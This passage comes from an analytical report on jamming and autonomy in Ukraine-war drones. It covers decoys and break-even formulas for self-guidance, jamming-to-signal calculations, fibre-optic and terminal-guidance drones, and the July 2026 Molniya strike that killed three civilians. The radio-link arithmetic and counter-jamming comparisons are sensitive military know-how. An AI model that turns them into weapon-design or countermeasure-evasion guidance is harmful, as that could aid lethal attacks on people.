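This version assumes that decoys never fool the pilots. Breaking Defense reports that Ukrainian decoys routinely trick Russian drone operators and artillery officers into wasting ammunition, although machine-vision algorithms are even easier to deceive. If decoys also fool pilots on 20 percent of flights, p_h falls to 0.48 and the threshold to about 69 percent. If they fool pilots and software equally often, the threshold returns to 50 percent, because the pilot's advantage comes only from being fooled less often.

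A fooled drone may also hit something that its owners badly want to avoid hitting. Let c be the cost of striking a wrong object, measured against the value of a correct hit. To keep the sum simple, suppose that every fooled drone that would have hit its target hits a wrong object instead, and that pilots make no such mistakes. Self-guidance then wins when

j > 1 − p_a[1 − d(1 + c)]/p_h.

The table gives the share of flights that the enemy must jam before self-guidance becomes the better choice.

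| Chance of fooling the recogniser | Wrong strike costs nothing extra (c = 0) | Costs as much as a hit gains (c = 1) | Costs three times as much (c = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 55% | 60% | 70% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 75% | never |
| 50% | 75% | never | never |

Hitting an inflatable tank belongs in the first cost column because the attacker loses only the drone. Hitting a bus or a friendly vehicle belongs further right. In the cells marked "never", self-guidance is worthless even as a backup, because the army does at least as well with a drone that crashes when it loses its link. This is the best quantitative argument for restraint, but it depends on the army counting the cost of hitting the wrong target. An army that cares little about civilians will assign a low c to the bus and adopt self-guidance sooner.

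Deception also does not restore a jammed link. If the enemy jams 90 percent of flights and fools half of all recognisers, a hundred operator-guided drones score 6 hits and a hundred self-guided ones score 15. If wrong strikes carry no extra penalty, the army will choose the self-guided drones even though the enemy often fools their software, and then look for software that is harder to fool. Proponents of the five-step argument expect that search to end in weapons that adapt.

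### Pressure to field unreliable weapons anyway

A military can want reliable weapons and still misjudge which ones are reliable. Horowitz describes "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when people think it works better than it does and stop looking for errors. Later there may be a "trust gap", when people underrate a technology that has improved. Self-interest keeps a military from using unreliable weapons only if it knows how well they work, and an enemy who saves a new countermeasure for battle can make earlier tests misleading.

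Fear of defeat can also lead militaries to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Horowitz argues that nuclear states are more likely to integrate AI in dangerous ways if they doubt that their own weapons would survive a first strike. He also describes the Soviet Perimeter system, which by most accounts would transfer launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. If those accounts are right, the Soviet military prepared for losing contact with its leaders by automating the transfer of launch authority, but it still gave that authority to people. An army losing a conventional war might take similar risks with drones, whose failures would do much less harm.

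Requiring human approval may have made the Altius drone less effective. Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front* reports that Ukraine's security service stopped using the drones in 2024 because they lost communication and failed to hit targets. The account comes from The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). Anduril says its drones hit a significant number of Russian targets, and Britain later ordered more of them for Ukraine. A drone that must wait for approval is at a disadvantage when its link fails. But the Altius may have missed for other reasons, such as poor navigation under jamming, so its failure is only weak evidence that requiring approval was a mistake.

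There is little to learn from the Switchblade's record in Ukraine. A year after the smaller Switchblade 300 debuted there, the US Army said it would stop buying it, possibly because of its cost and limited success against vehicles, according to the Kyiv Independent's *‘Battle-tested in Ukraine’* (late 2024). At that time, nobody had published how many of the larger 600s Ukraine had received.

Militaries also don't have to use a weapon the way its manufacturer intended. The Turkish company STM says a human operator fully performs the precision strikes of its Kargu-2 drone. A 2021 United Nations report described Libyan government forces using the Kargu-2 without a data link against retreating fighters, which led some analysts to call the drone fully autonomous. STM disputes this. Russia's V2U is a clearer case of a military letting a machine select targets, if Ukrainian intelligence is right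 about it.

An army may also keep a person involved in name only. ARI expects that short decision times and excessive trust in machines will turn supervision into "rubber-stamping", so counting the weapons that require human approval would overstate how much control people have.

### Choosing the target class, area and time

Horowitz (2025) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a commander exercises judgment when authorising force, before the weapon is launched. He imagines a missile sent into an area without communications. A commander approves the use of force and an operator fires the missile, which then turns on its seeker, uses computer vision to find an aircraft, and destroys it. Nobody can overrule the missile after launch, but Horowitz points out that this is also true of existing radar-guided missiles, and that the new one differs only in having a smarter seeker. The US government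 opposes the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies a level of supervision that many existing precision weapons don't meet.

If human control consists of decisions made before launch, jamming the weapon afterwards does not reduce that control. The commander relies on limits to the target class, the area and the time. How much control these limits provide depends on what else is in the area during that time. Suppose a recogniser mistakes 2 percent of civilian vehicles for tanks, its errors are independent, and the drone passes every vehicle in its area before finding a real tank. With 5 civilian vehicles in the area, the chance of at least one mistake is about 10 percent. With 50, it is about 64 percent. A longer flight also raises the chance, because more vehicles drive into the area.

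Horowitz accepts that some environments suit this kind of control better than others. He finds it easier to imagine autonomous aircraft attacking enemy bombers than an autonomous tank, which would probably need a lot of human oversight because it would encounter so many different circumstances and targets. This distinction weakens his argument, because most small drones attack targets on the ground.

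The enemy can also undermine the limits. Tanks can leave a small search area before the drones arrive, as in Just Security's case of the scattered formation, and the attacker must then accept failure or enlarge the area. Decoys and camouflage can raise the error rate above the one the commander relied on. A decision made in advance can also rest on bad information. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. That error didn't require jamming or an autonomous weapon, but a weapon that nobody can recall leaves less time to discover a similar error.

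### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal for moving control earlier. They cite Ekelhof (2019) and Eklund (2020), who identified four common elements in definitions of meaningful human control: operators with adequate training and information, a means of intervening in time, a predictable and reliable system, and accountability throughout the system's life. Jamming directly defeats the means of intervening. Hepworth and colleagues add that continuous supervision makes a system easier to attack because it depends on a link the enemy can disrupt.

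One proposed alternative to control is "meaningful human command". The commander tells the machine the purpose of the mission, the desired result, the limits and the acceptable risk. The machine decides how to achieve the result, and may delegate parts of the task to other machines. Humans remain accountable through the ordinary chain of command, as they do when subordinates use their own initiative.

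Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional unmanned vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes the vehicle offers, tells it to put concealment above speed, and orders it to report with a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5 percent to the travel time. When dust makes the vehicle easier to spot, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 percent. A fallen tree then blocks the route, and the only suitable detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle sends the commander a message, which doesn't get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through the detour and approves.

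This seems sensible for an ambulance. If the vehicle were a weapon that went beyond its search area, however, the commander could approve of an attack afterwards but could not undo it. Supporters of Article 36's standard, which requires control over each individual attack, can fairly object that "command" weakens the standard by substituting later approval for a decision. Hepworth and colleagues say that their approach "does not attempt to predict the actions of the machine agent", and instead shapes the agent's decisions through constraints and preferences. That gives up much of the predictability that Ekelhof and Eklund list among the elements of control.

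Other critics of the phrase "meaningful human control" want a stricter standard. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) also calls "meaningful" too vague, but proposes "mindful" human control, based on deliberate, conscious judgment. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, reads the June 2026 White House memorandum as requiring AI systems that people can cut off as soon as they go wrong (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). A weapon whose communications are jammed could meet that requirement only by stopping itself.

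Defenders of command can answer that engineers should make some limits absolute, so that a weapon breaks off if it reaches one and cannot ask for permission. Hepworth and colleagues say that machines should act within "certified and bounded" behaviour. But absolute limits remove some of the initiative that made command attractive under jamming. The case for control before launch is therefore stronger for weapons with fixed limits than for the adaptive ones that the five-step argument predicts.

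### Five disputed points of fact

The two sides also disagree about values, such as how much weight to give a mistaken strike, but much of the dispute depends on five points of fact.

1. Whether people can still choose targets under heavy jamming. Defenders of human control expect protected links and terminal guidance to be enough for most attacks. Their opponents expect armies at war to let drones choose targets, and to do so because of jamming rather than a shortage of pilots.
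2. How easily an enemy can fool recognition software in the field, and how much more easily than it can fool a pilot.
3. Whether engineers can update weapons between missions as fast as the enemy invents new tricks. If they can, the weapon doesn't have to adapt by itself.
4. Whether people can predict and correct a weapon that does adapt, for example by testing it within fixed limits.
5. Whether militaries keep their limits on autonomy when those limits put them at a disadvantage, or rewrite and reinterpret them.

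## How jamming cuts the operator's link, and what has replaced it

An ordinary small attack drone depends on two radio signals. The control uplink carries the pilot's commands to the drone, and the video downlink carries the camera's picture back. Losing either signal usually ruins the attack, because the pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone can't steer without the uplink and relies entirely on the downlink to see where the drone is going.

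Drones that fly further often need a third signal, satellite navigation. The satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, so their signals arrive so weak that a small transmitter nearby can drown them out. An enemy can also broadcast counterfeit signals that make the drone's receiver calculate the wrong position. An FPV pilot who can see the road below may hardly notice, but a fixed-wing drone flying to a map reference will miss by the size of the position error.

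A drone that loses satellite navigation needs another way to work out where it is, and one that loses its control link needs something else to steer it. Neither fix obviously requires a machine that picks targets, let alone one that invents tactics.

### Why the link fails close to the target

A jammer works by making the noise at a receiver stronger than the signal. In free space, the power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance. If the controller and the jammer have equal antennas, and all of the jammer's power falls in the band that the drone uses, the ratio of jamming to signal at the drone is

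J/S = (P_j/P_t)(d_link/d_jam)²

where P_j is the jammer's power, P_t is the controller's power, d_link is the distance from controller to drone, and d_jam is the distance from jammer to drone.

If a 1-watt controller is 5 kilometres from the drone and a 10-watt jammer is 500 metres from it, the jammer has ten times the power and is ten times closer, so J/S is 10 × 10² = 1,000. This is 30 decibels (dB), since every factor of ten counts as 10 dB. Engineers can counter this by spreading the control signal over a wide band in a pattern that the drone's receiver can recombine, while the noise stays spread out. If this gains 20 dB, a factor of 100, the jamming is still 10 dB stronger than the control signal.

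Most of the jammer's advantage here comes from being close to the drone. Defenders tend to put jammers near what they want to protect, so the link works for most of the flight and fails at the end. The table shows this for the same equipment, with the drone flying straight at a target 5.5 kilometres from the pilot and the jammer beside the target. Positive numbers mean the jamming is stronger than the signal.

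| Distance left to the target | J/S at the drone | J/S after a 20 dB spreading gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 km | −3.1 dB | −23.1 dB |
| 2.5 km | 11.6 dB | −8.4 dB |
| 1.5 km | 18.5 dB | −1.5 dB |
| 1 km | 23.1 dB | 3.1 dB |
| 500 m | 30 dB | 10 dB |

If the link fails as soon as the jamming is stronger than the signal, the pilot loses the drone about 1.3 kilometres from the target. Without spreading, the link would fail at about 4.2 kilometres. Real receivers need some margin, so they fail a little farther from the target. At 100 kilometres per hour, a drone takes about 48 seconds to fly the last 1.3 kilometres.

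The same jammer interferes less with the video downlink, because the pilot's receiver is 5.5 kilometres from the jammer. If the drone also transmits at 1 watt, the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) at that receiver is only about 9 dB when the drone is 500 metres from its target. But video carries much more data than steering commands, which leaves less room for spreading the signal, and an enemy who finds the pilots can point a jammer at them.

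The formula also omits terrain. As a drone dives at a lorry, trees and hills come between it and its pilot, while a jammer beside the lorry still has a clear line of sight to the drone. Even a drone that links to its operator by satellite can lose the signal. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment, says this happens to the Hornet attack drone, which uses a Starlink terminal, in sharp manoeuvres or steep dives, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Business Insider report. Armies would therefore have some use for software that finishes the dive even without jamming.

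### Better radio links

Armies have tried at least five answers to jamming, which leave the pilot with different amounts of control.

| Answer | What it changes | Pilot's control in the last seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Changing frequency | Moves the link to where the jamming is weaker | Full, if the link holds |
| Relay | Shortens the radio path to the drone | Full, if the link holds |
| Fibre-optic cable | Replaces the radio | Full, unless the cable breaks |
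| Visual navigation | Replaces satellite navigation | Depends on whatever link the drone has |
| Terminal guidance | Software steers to a target the pilot chose | At most, the power to call off the attack |

A drone that changes frequency forces the jammer to guess which band it is using or to cover more spectrum. If the drone in the example could use any of ten separate bands, and the jammer had to cover them all, only a tenth of the jammer's power would fall on the band in use. That would cancel the jammer's remaining 10 dB advantage at 500 metres. The defender can respond with a more powerful jammer, or with a receiver that finds the band in use.

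A relay, usually a second drone, lowers J/S by retransmitting the pilot's signal from closer to the attacking drone. If a 1-watt relay follows 1 kilometre behind the attacking drone, J/S at 500 metres from the jammer falls from 30 dB to 16 dB, and spreading then puts the signal 4 dB above the jamming. The relay is 1.5 kilometres from the jammer, where the table shows that the pilot's signal just survives. The method requires a second aircraft, which the enemy can shoot down.

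Starlink avoids the long path along the ground. Many drone makers choose radio control and $300 Starlink terminals, according to a Financial Times article that the Russian state outlet InoSMI translated under the title *Россия мастерски переиграла Киев* (2026). People in the industry think the terminals are hard to jam because they use steerable antennas, several frequencies and strong signals from low-orbit satellites.

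Russian sources dispute this. According to Российская газета's *Командир РФ Варяг рассказал о дронах ВСУ "Баба-яга" на оптоволокне* (2026), the war correspondent Dmitry Steshin described a new device that supposedly cuts Ukrainian drones off from Starlink. Steshin said that each device protects about 20 square kilometres and that about twenty of them cover the whole Novorossiya highway, a Russian supply route. This claim about a Russian "wonder weapon" comes from a state newspaper, and the Financial Times was still reporting in November that manufacturers preferred Starlink. If Steshin is right and the protected area is a circle, its radius is about 2.5 kilometres, so a drone attacking a lorry at the centre would fly the last minute and a half without a link.

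### Fibre-optic cable

Fibre-optic drones are the main evidence that a pilot can beat jamming and keep full control. The drone unwinds a cable thinner than fishing line as it flies, and the cable carries commands and video, so there is no radio link to jam. The pilot gets a clear picture until impact and can turn away at the last moment, which is more control than most radio pilots had even without jamming.

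Sutea (2026) recounts in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* that Russia first used these drones on a large scale in August 2024, against the Ukrainian force that had crossed into its Kursk region. Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles than Russia there and withdrew in March 2025, which Sutea attributes partly to the drones. Ukraine's force also depended on a single supply road, which would have made it vulnerable to any drone that could reach the road, so the campaign doesn't isolate the effect of the cable. But it does show that one of the war's most successful responses to severe jamming was to control drones through a cable, which required no added autonomy.

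The range of fibre-optic drones has grown quickly. A Russian serviceman who winds the spools told Звезда, in *Дроновод сообщил об увеличении дальности оптоволоконных БПЛА в пять раз* (2026), that 10 kilometres was once a serious achievement and that spools now reach 50. In Gwara Media's *Russians expand area for using fiber optic drones in Kharkiv Oblast* (2026), Ukrainian drone operator Serhii Lavrentiev also said Russian cables reach 50 kilometres, up from 20 or 30 in 2025. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) reports that most Ukrainian units worked at 15 to 25 kilometres in January, although some flew much further.

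Cost has become a serious limit on fibre-optic drones. The Financial Times reports that high-quality fibre rose from about $4 to almost $30 per kilometre in the spring of 2026, partly because data centres need it too. Oleksandr Yakovenko, founder of the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Industries, said the fibre for a 30-kilometre drone can cost nearly $1,000. It would have cost about $120 at the old price. At $30 per kilometre, any cable longer than 10 kilometres costs more than a Starlink terminal, whereas at $4 only cables longer than 75 kilometres did.

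Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout triggers massive fiber optic cable shortage* (November 2026) cites an even steeper price rise, a tenfold increase reported by the Ukrainian firm BlueBird Tech. A Ukrainian trader told the Financial Times that Russia buys centrally and in bulk from Chinese suppliers, while Ukraine splits its orders among hundreds of companies and middlemen. An army that prefers to keep its pilots in control may therefore be unable to afford the cable.

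The cable also hurts the drone's performance. Samuel Bendett, an expert on Russian drones, says in CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields* that the spool makes these drones larger, heavier and slower, and so easier to shoot. Soldiers complained to CEPA about the limited range and long preparation time. Ukrainska Pravda reports that the spool weighs more than a kilogram and that fibre has failed to unwind properly in flight. One crew made three or four runs under fire to fetch drones that turned out to be defective. A manufacturer said the bare glass fibre is ruined if the winding machine kinks it, winds it unevenly or pulls it too tight.

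Enemies have responded to fibre-optic drones mostly with physical force. Sutea lists shotguns, barriers, radar tripwires and acoustic sensors. A Russian air-defence commander said that troops use FPV drones, anti-aircraft guns and machine guns against heavy Ukrainian drones on fibre, according to Российская газета, which cited RIA Novosti and the Russian defence ministry. He put the chance of jamming one at "50-50", which makes little sense for a drone that has no radio link. The lack of a radio signal also makes these drones hard to find. The Ukrainian adviser Serhii Beskrestnov warned in NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) that the fixed-wing Molniya on fibre flies at 50 metres and emits no radio signal.

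A better gun or net calls for a faster or tougher drone, not one that makes more decisions. Most countermeasures to fibre-optic drones therefore don't fit the five-step argument, which assumes that each countermeasure requires smarter software.

### Navigation by camera

Zhluktenko says some Ukrainian drones can follow a set route without satellite navigation by matching camera images to stored satellite maps. Snow, fog and darkness can hide landmarks, and fields that all look the same offer few matches.

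This changes little about human control while the drone has a working link, but it matters more once the link is gone, because a drone that can still navigate can fly for much longer without anyone watching. If the target is a fuel depot or a bridge, people have already chosen it, and the drone only has to reach the right coordinates. A convoy's position from half an hour ago is much less useful, because somebody or something has to find the convoy again at the end of the flight.

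### Terminal guidance: The Fourth Law's drone

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company run by Yaroslav Azhnyuk, makes a terminal guidance module called the TFL-1. Reporters for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) saw the module working on a small FPV drone.

The drone carries a camera and a small computer with a neural network, trained on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. In the test that NPR watched, an employee drove an old car along a dirt road while a pilot with the call sign Professor flew the drone with a control stick. Professor selected the car, and a red flash on the monitor showed that the drone had locked on. Professor then let go of the stick, and the drone flew itself to the moving car, continually correcting its course. The system takes over for the last 500 metres. A combat version would carry explosives.

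Azhnyuk compares the drones to "calculators" and says they are no more likely to rise up than a warehouse of artillery shells. That fairly describes the drone in the test, but Azhnyuk also told NPR that the same sort of image-recognition tools can be used to choose a target autonomously. The limit on the drone's autonomy therefore comes from how the company and the army set it up.

A range of 500 metres is also too short on its own with the equipment in the table, because the pilot loses the link 1.3 kilometres from the target, about half a minute before the software would take over. The relay in the earlier example keeps the link alive down to 500 metres, where the pilot can lock on and hand control to the software. Together, these two fairly modest fixes can get the drone to its target when neither could alone, and a person still picks the target.

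### Whether the pilot can still abort

A head of testing at The Fourth Law, who uses the call sign Stab, told NPR that the safeguard against drones going rogue is that humans select the target. They do this before the drone locks on. Whether anyone can stop the drone after that depends on whether the operator's link still works and how the drone is designed.

While the uplink works, engineers can let the pilot cancel the lock, for example by moving the stick again. When the enemy has jammed the uplink, no design of the controls can get that command through. Terminal guidance exists mainly for attacks with a jammed uplink, so an army should assume that the pilot often cannot abort in the attacks where the software matters most. If the uplink works but the video has failed, the pilot could send the command but would have no picture to base it on.

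At 100 kilometres per hour, the drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. In that time, a vehicle's crew could surrender or a bus could pull up beside the vehicle, but not much else is likely to change. This is a real loss of control, though armies already accept a similar one with fire-and-forget missiles. A drone that locked on from 3 kilometres would fly for almost two minutes without anyone able to stop it. Locking on from farther away therefore overcomes wider jamming, but lengthens the time during which the drone can't be recalled.

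Terminal guidance can fail in a worse way if the tracker loses its target. Smoke or trees may hide the vehicle for a few seconds, and the software may then pick up a similar one nearby. The drone then hits a vehicle the pilot did not choose, although nobody authorized it to select targets. Engineers can reduce this risk by making the drone break off when the match becomes doubtful, but this also stops some good attacks. It is the only kind of abort that jamming cannot block, because it needs no link.

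### How much terminal guidance improves the odds

Published hit rates are rough. CSIS estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raises strike success from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so the same number of drones would hit 3.5 to 8 times as many targets. If the 70–80 percent rate is right, further autonomy could add at most 20 to 30 hits per hundred drones, which weakens the military case for making drones much more autonomous.

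But these ranges don't come from a trial in which guided and unguided drones attacked the same targets under the same jamming. Pilots may also save the better drones for the better targets, which would make the software look more useful than it is. And the figures provide little information about attacks that never start because the pilot loses the link before finding a target to lock onto.

Soldiers' accounts are consistent with the CSIS figures. The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones* reports that a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex hit what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away. "Without additional guidance we wouldn't have reached it," Mex said. This one hit can't establish a success rate or that the object was a tank rather than a decoy.

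Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer, served on a Ukrainian FPV team between late 2024 and early 2025 and came away disillusioned with drones that were "highly susceptible" to jamming. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, accepts that Jajcay was right at the time but argues that terminal guidance has since made drones less vulnerable to jamming.

### How common each answer is in late 2026

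Estimates of the share of drones that use fibre-optic cable vary widely. In January, Serhii Melnyk of Ukraine's 69th centre told Ukrainska Pravda that they made up no more than 15 percent of drones along the whole front. In September, Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that they made up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. On the Russian side, Lavrentiev said in May that 90 percent of attack drones in one part of the Kharkiv region used fibre.

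These figures can all be right, because they cover different forces, places and months. Deliveries give a rough check on the Ukrainian total. The defence ministry received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through its procurement agency in 2025, and more than 92 percent of that number in under four months of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). At that pace, it would receive a little over a million in a year. РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026) puts Ukraine's output of FPV drones at 8 to 9 million for the year, so the agency's fibre-optic purchases would be about one in eight of them.

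Units also buy their own. An officer of the National Guard's Khartiia unit told Ukrainska Pravda that the state directly supplied at most about a third of what units need. If other channels supplied the rest everywhere, fibre's share would be somewhat over one in three. Ukraine's overall share probably lies between these estimates, and Russia's is probably higher.

Even this range depends on uncertain totals. The Financial Times reports that Ukraine plans for at least 3 million FPV drones, far below РБК-Україна's figure. It also cites an estimate by the Chinese investment bank Huatai that sales of fibre for drones could reach 146 million kilometres in 2026. At 20 kilometres per spool, that is enough for 7.3 million drones, more than the article's forecast of 6.5 million from Russia and Ukraine together.

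Nobody has published a comparable percentage for terminal guidance, but its use has clearly spread. In mid-2025, neither side was fielding AI drones at scale, according to an Institute for the Study of War report cited in Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* describes dozens of such systems in Ukrainian service, some of them in thousands of drones, and says that Russia uses the technology too. In August 2026, Zhluktenko said that a significant share of modern Ukrainian drones had a target lock. NPR reports that dozens of units use The Fourth Law's drone.

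Small Wars Journal likewise calls flying without a constant live link "fairly common" in Ukraine. It treats the machines' full authority to select and strike targets as the new element in the disputed swarm test. Visual navigation is also in use, but apparently on fewer drones, because Zhluktenko says only "part" of Ukraine's systems use it.

Jamming is not the only reason for this growth. 24 Канал reports that Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian firm Frontline Robotics told Business Insider that autonomous functions also let one operator control more drones at once. Ukraine's defence ministry says it has technology that automates up to 95 percent of the work of intercepting enemy drones, with the operator only designating the target. That figure measures the software's share of the work, but the operator still makes the decision that matters most for control.

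### Where terminal guidance runs out

The evidence so far supports a fairly narrow version of the argument's first step. Jamming has made armies use software to steer the last part of the flight in many attacks, but in most of the systems described here a person still chooses the target. Fibre-optic control sometimes makes even this use of software unnecessary.

The operator's radio link is hardest to replace far behind the front. Axe describes Ukraine's "middle-strike" drones, fixed-wing aircraft that since the spring of 2026 have attacked supply convoys up to about 150 miles (240 kilometres) behind the front. No fibre spool now in use comes close to that length, and because the targets move, coordinates loaded before launch soon go out of date. Operators therefore depend on Starlink or another long radio link to find a lorry and lock onto it.

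Wide jamming is therefore a serious problem for these drones. If a drone can lock onto a target only within 500 metres, and jammers protect 2.5 kilometres around the road, as Steshin claims, it would have to fly 2 kilometres with neither a pilot nor a target. The army using it could attack convoys where there is less jamming, but if it is losing drones over a supply road, it also has an obvious reason to let them search for lorries by themselves. Even then, each drone would need only a stored route and a fixed description of a lorry.

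## Drones that choose their own targets in the Ukraine war

Russia seems to have already built a drone of roughly this kind, although it searched for fuel tanks rather than lorries. In July 2026, one of these drones killed three people in the south-eastern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The attack is the best-documented case in this war of a weapon selecting its own target.

### The strike of 6 July 2026

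About half a dozen small Russian drones approached the city on 6 July. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that one was flying toward a petrol station when it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the three people killed as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

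The drone was a Molniya, a fixed-wing aircraft made of foam and plywood. Russian volunteers first built it in garages for about $300 apiece, and the state then paid to mass-produce it, according to Kateryna Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (CSIS, April 2026). A pilot normally flies it by radio.

In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported for The New York Times that the drone had no antenna. Ukrainian officials said it carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American chipmaker Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars and that can run a neural network on board. The computer was not encrypted, so investigators could read its contents. They described images of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera's view to stay on course, and code showing that its developers had trained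 it to attack certain kinds of objects, including propane tanks.

According to investigators' reconstruction of the flight, operators set a particular petrol station as the drone's destination before launch. The drone then followed landmarks across country without a pilot. Near the station, its software searched the camera picture for objects it had learned to recognise and picked one, most likely a propane tank. The drone was steering toward that object when it hit the building.

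People had chosen the petrol station, despite headlines such as *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). One could argue that the software chose only an aim point. Russia's Lancet drone reportedly steers for weak points on a vehicle that an operator has already selected, and few people would call that choosing a target. But a Lancet operator has seen the vehicle, whereas nobody was watching when the Molniya arrived. Its software would presumably have attacked a matching tank at the wrong station too.

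The same software can also follow a much less specific order. Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian adviser on electronic warfare, says in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) that operators can give such a drone a direction, show it what a warehouse looks like and tell it to attack the first one it sees. The drone is then clearly selecting its own target, because no person has picked a particular warehouse. The Zaporizhzhia strike is a more limited example, because people had narrowed the choice to one site.

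The three deaths occurred because people sent an armed drone to a civilian petrol station in a city and the drone could not fly around a building, not because the recogniser misidentified something. Pilots also crash drones, but one with a working video link might have avoided the building.

### What reporters saw

Kramer's account relies on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team. Officials showed the reporters debris from two drones that had not exploded. The reporters photographed the computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that they were Jetson Orins. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The descriptions of the terrain images and the target code come from the officials.

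The missing antenna shows that nobody was steering by radio, but a drone flying to stored coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The terrain images don't prove that the drone chose its own targets. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons by the Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, notes that Tomahawk cruise missiles already navigated by matching pictures of the ground in the 1980s. The computer could be running only navigation software. According to The Insider, Ukrainian intelligence reported in August that it had found the same model of computer in a new Russian cruise missile.

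The target code is better evidence of Russian experiments with autonomous AI than the Nvidia module, because only the code distinguishes this drone from a small, cheap cruise missile. Bondar, however, told Kramer that the module was the strongest evidence. Outsiders have had less chance to check the code than any other item.

The reconstruction is still probably right. Before the fatal strike, Ukraine had found similar wreckage with a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna, according to Meduza. Beskrestnov had also published a picture of the autonomous version on 3 July, three days before the strike. Ukrainian officials have an interest in making Russian weapons look reckless, but they have also admitted to testing a similar weapon, which makes the accusation less useful as propaganda.

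It is much less clear how many of these drones Russia uses. Beskrestnov said on 3 July that Russia was deploying them "en masse" in Zaporizhzhia, according to Levytska's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026), while Kramer describes tests of an experimental system. In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), Beskrestnov says that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas of all kinds a month. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) puts launches toward Zaporizhzhia at up to ten a day, or about 300 a month. If both figures are right, Zaporizhzhia accounts for about 1 percent of the total, although it is one of the sectors where Russia tries out its newest drones. Neither figure counts the autonomous version separately.

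### The V2U

Beskrestnov thinks Russia developed the Molniya's software on an earlier drone, the V2U, which appeared in February 2025. Both reportedly run YOLOv5, a publicly available object-detection network. In its standard form, YOLOv5 takes a camera frame, draws a box around each object it finds, and gives each box a label and a confidence score. A drone could then simply attack the highest-scoring object with a permitted label. Training sets the network's internal numbers, which don't change in flight.

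The V2U lost its communications in stages. Early examples had a mobile network modem and satellite navigation, according to Euromaidan Press' *New Russian AI drones outsmart Ukraine’s electronic warfare*. CSIS reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 still had modems, but those from October and November did not. Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication* reports that Beskrestnov knew of at least three without one. Operators could perhaps have redirected the earlier drones in flight, but not the later ones.

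CSIS describes seven V2U drones that left their planned mission in May 2025 after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled it, and then attacked together. CSIS interprets this as autonomous target selection and group decision-making. But the incident came before the earliest drones that CSIS reports finding without modems, so these seven may have had modems that let an operator send them there. Even without an operator, a fixed rule could have produced the behaviour, such as an instruction to circle whenever the camera detects more than a certain number of vehicles.

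The drones have distinctive markings on their wings. Bondar infers that they may coordinate by using their cameras to recognise each other's markings, which would let the group scatter and regroup when it loses a member. CSIS says it cannot confirm this.

Bondar's assessment has changed a good deal since March 2025, when she told Nover, in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that her military contacts considered themselves "so far from real killer robots". The Institute for the Study of War wrote that year that drones with machine vision could track a moving target but still needed people to tell targets apart. By April 2026 Bondar had concluded that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

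### Ukraine's drones

Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, is Ukraine's best-known operation with AI-equipped drones. Operators picked the target groups, so the machines did not select targets in the usual sense. Software kept a drone on course if its link failed and, according to Just Security, could also identify and prioritise targets. If the link failed after an operator had selected a row of parked bombers, the software may have chosen which one to hit. The drone would still count as semi-autonomous under the American definition, because a person had picked the specific group.

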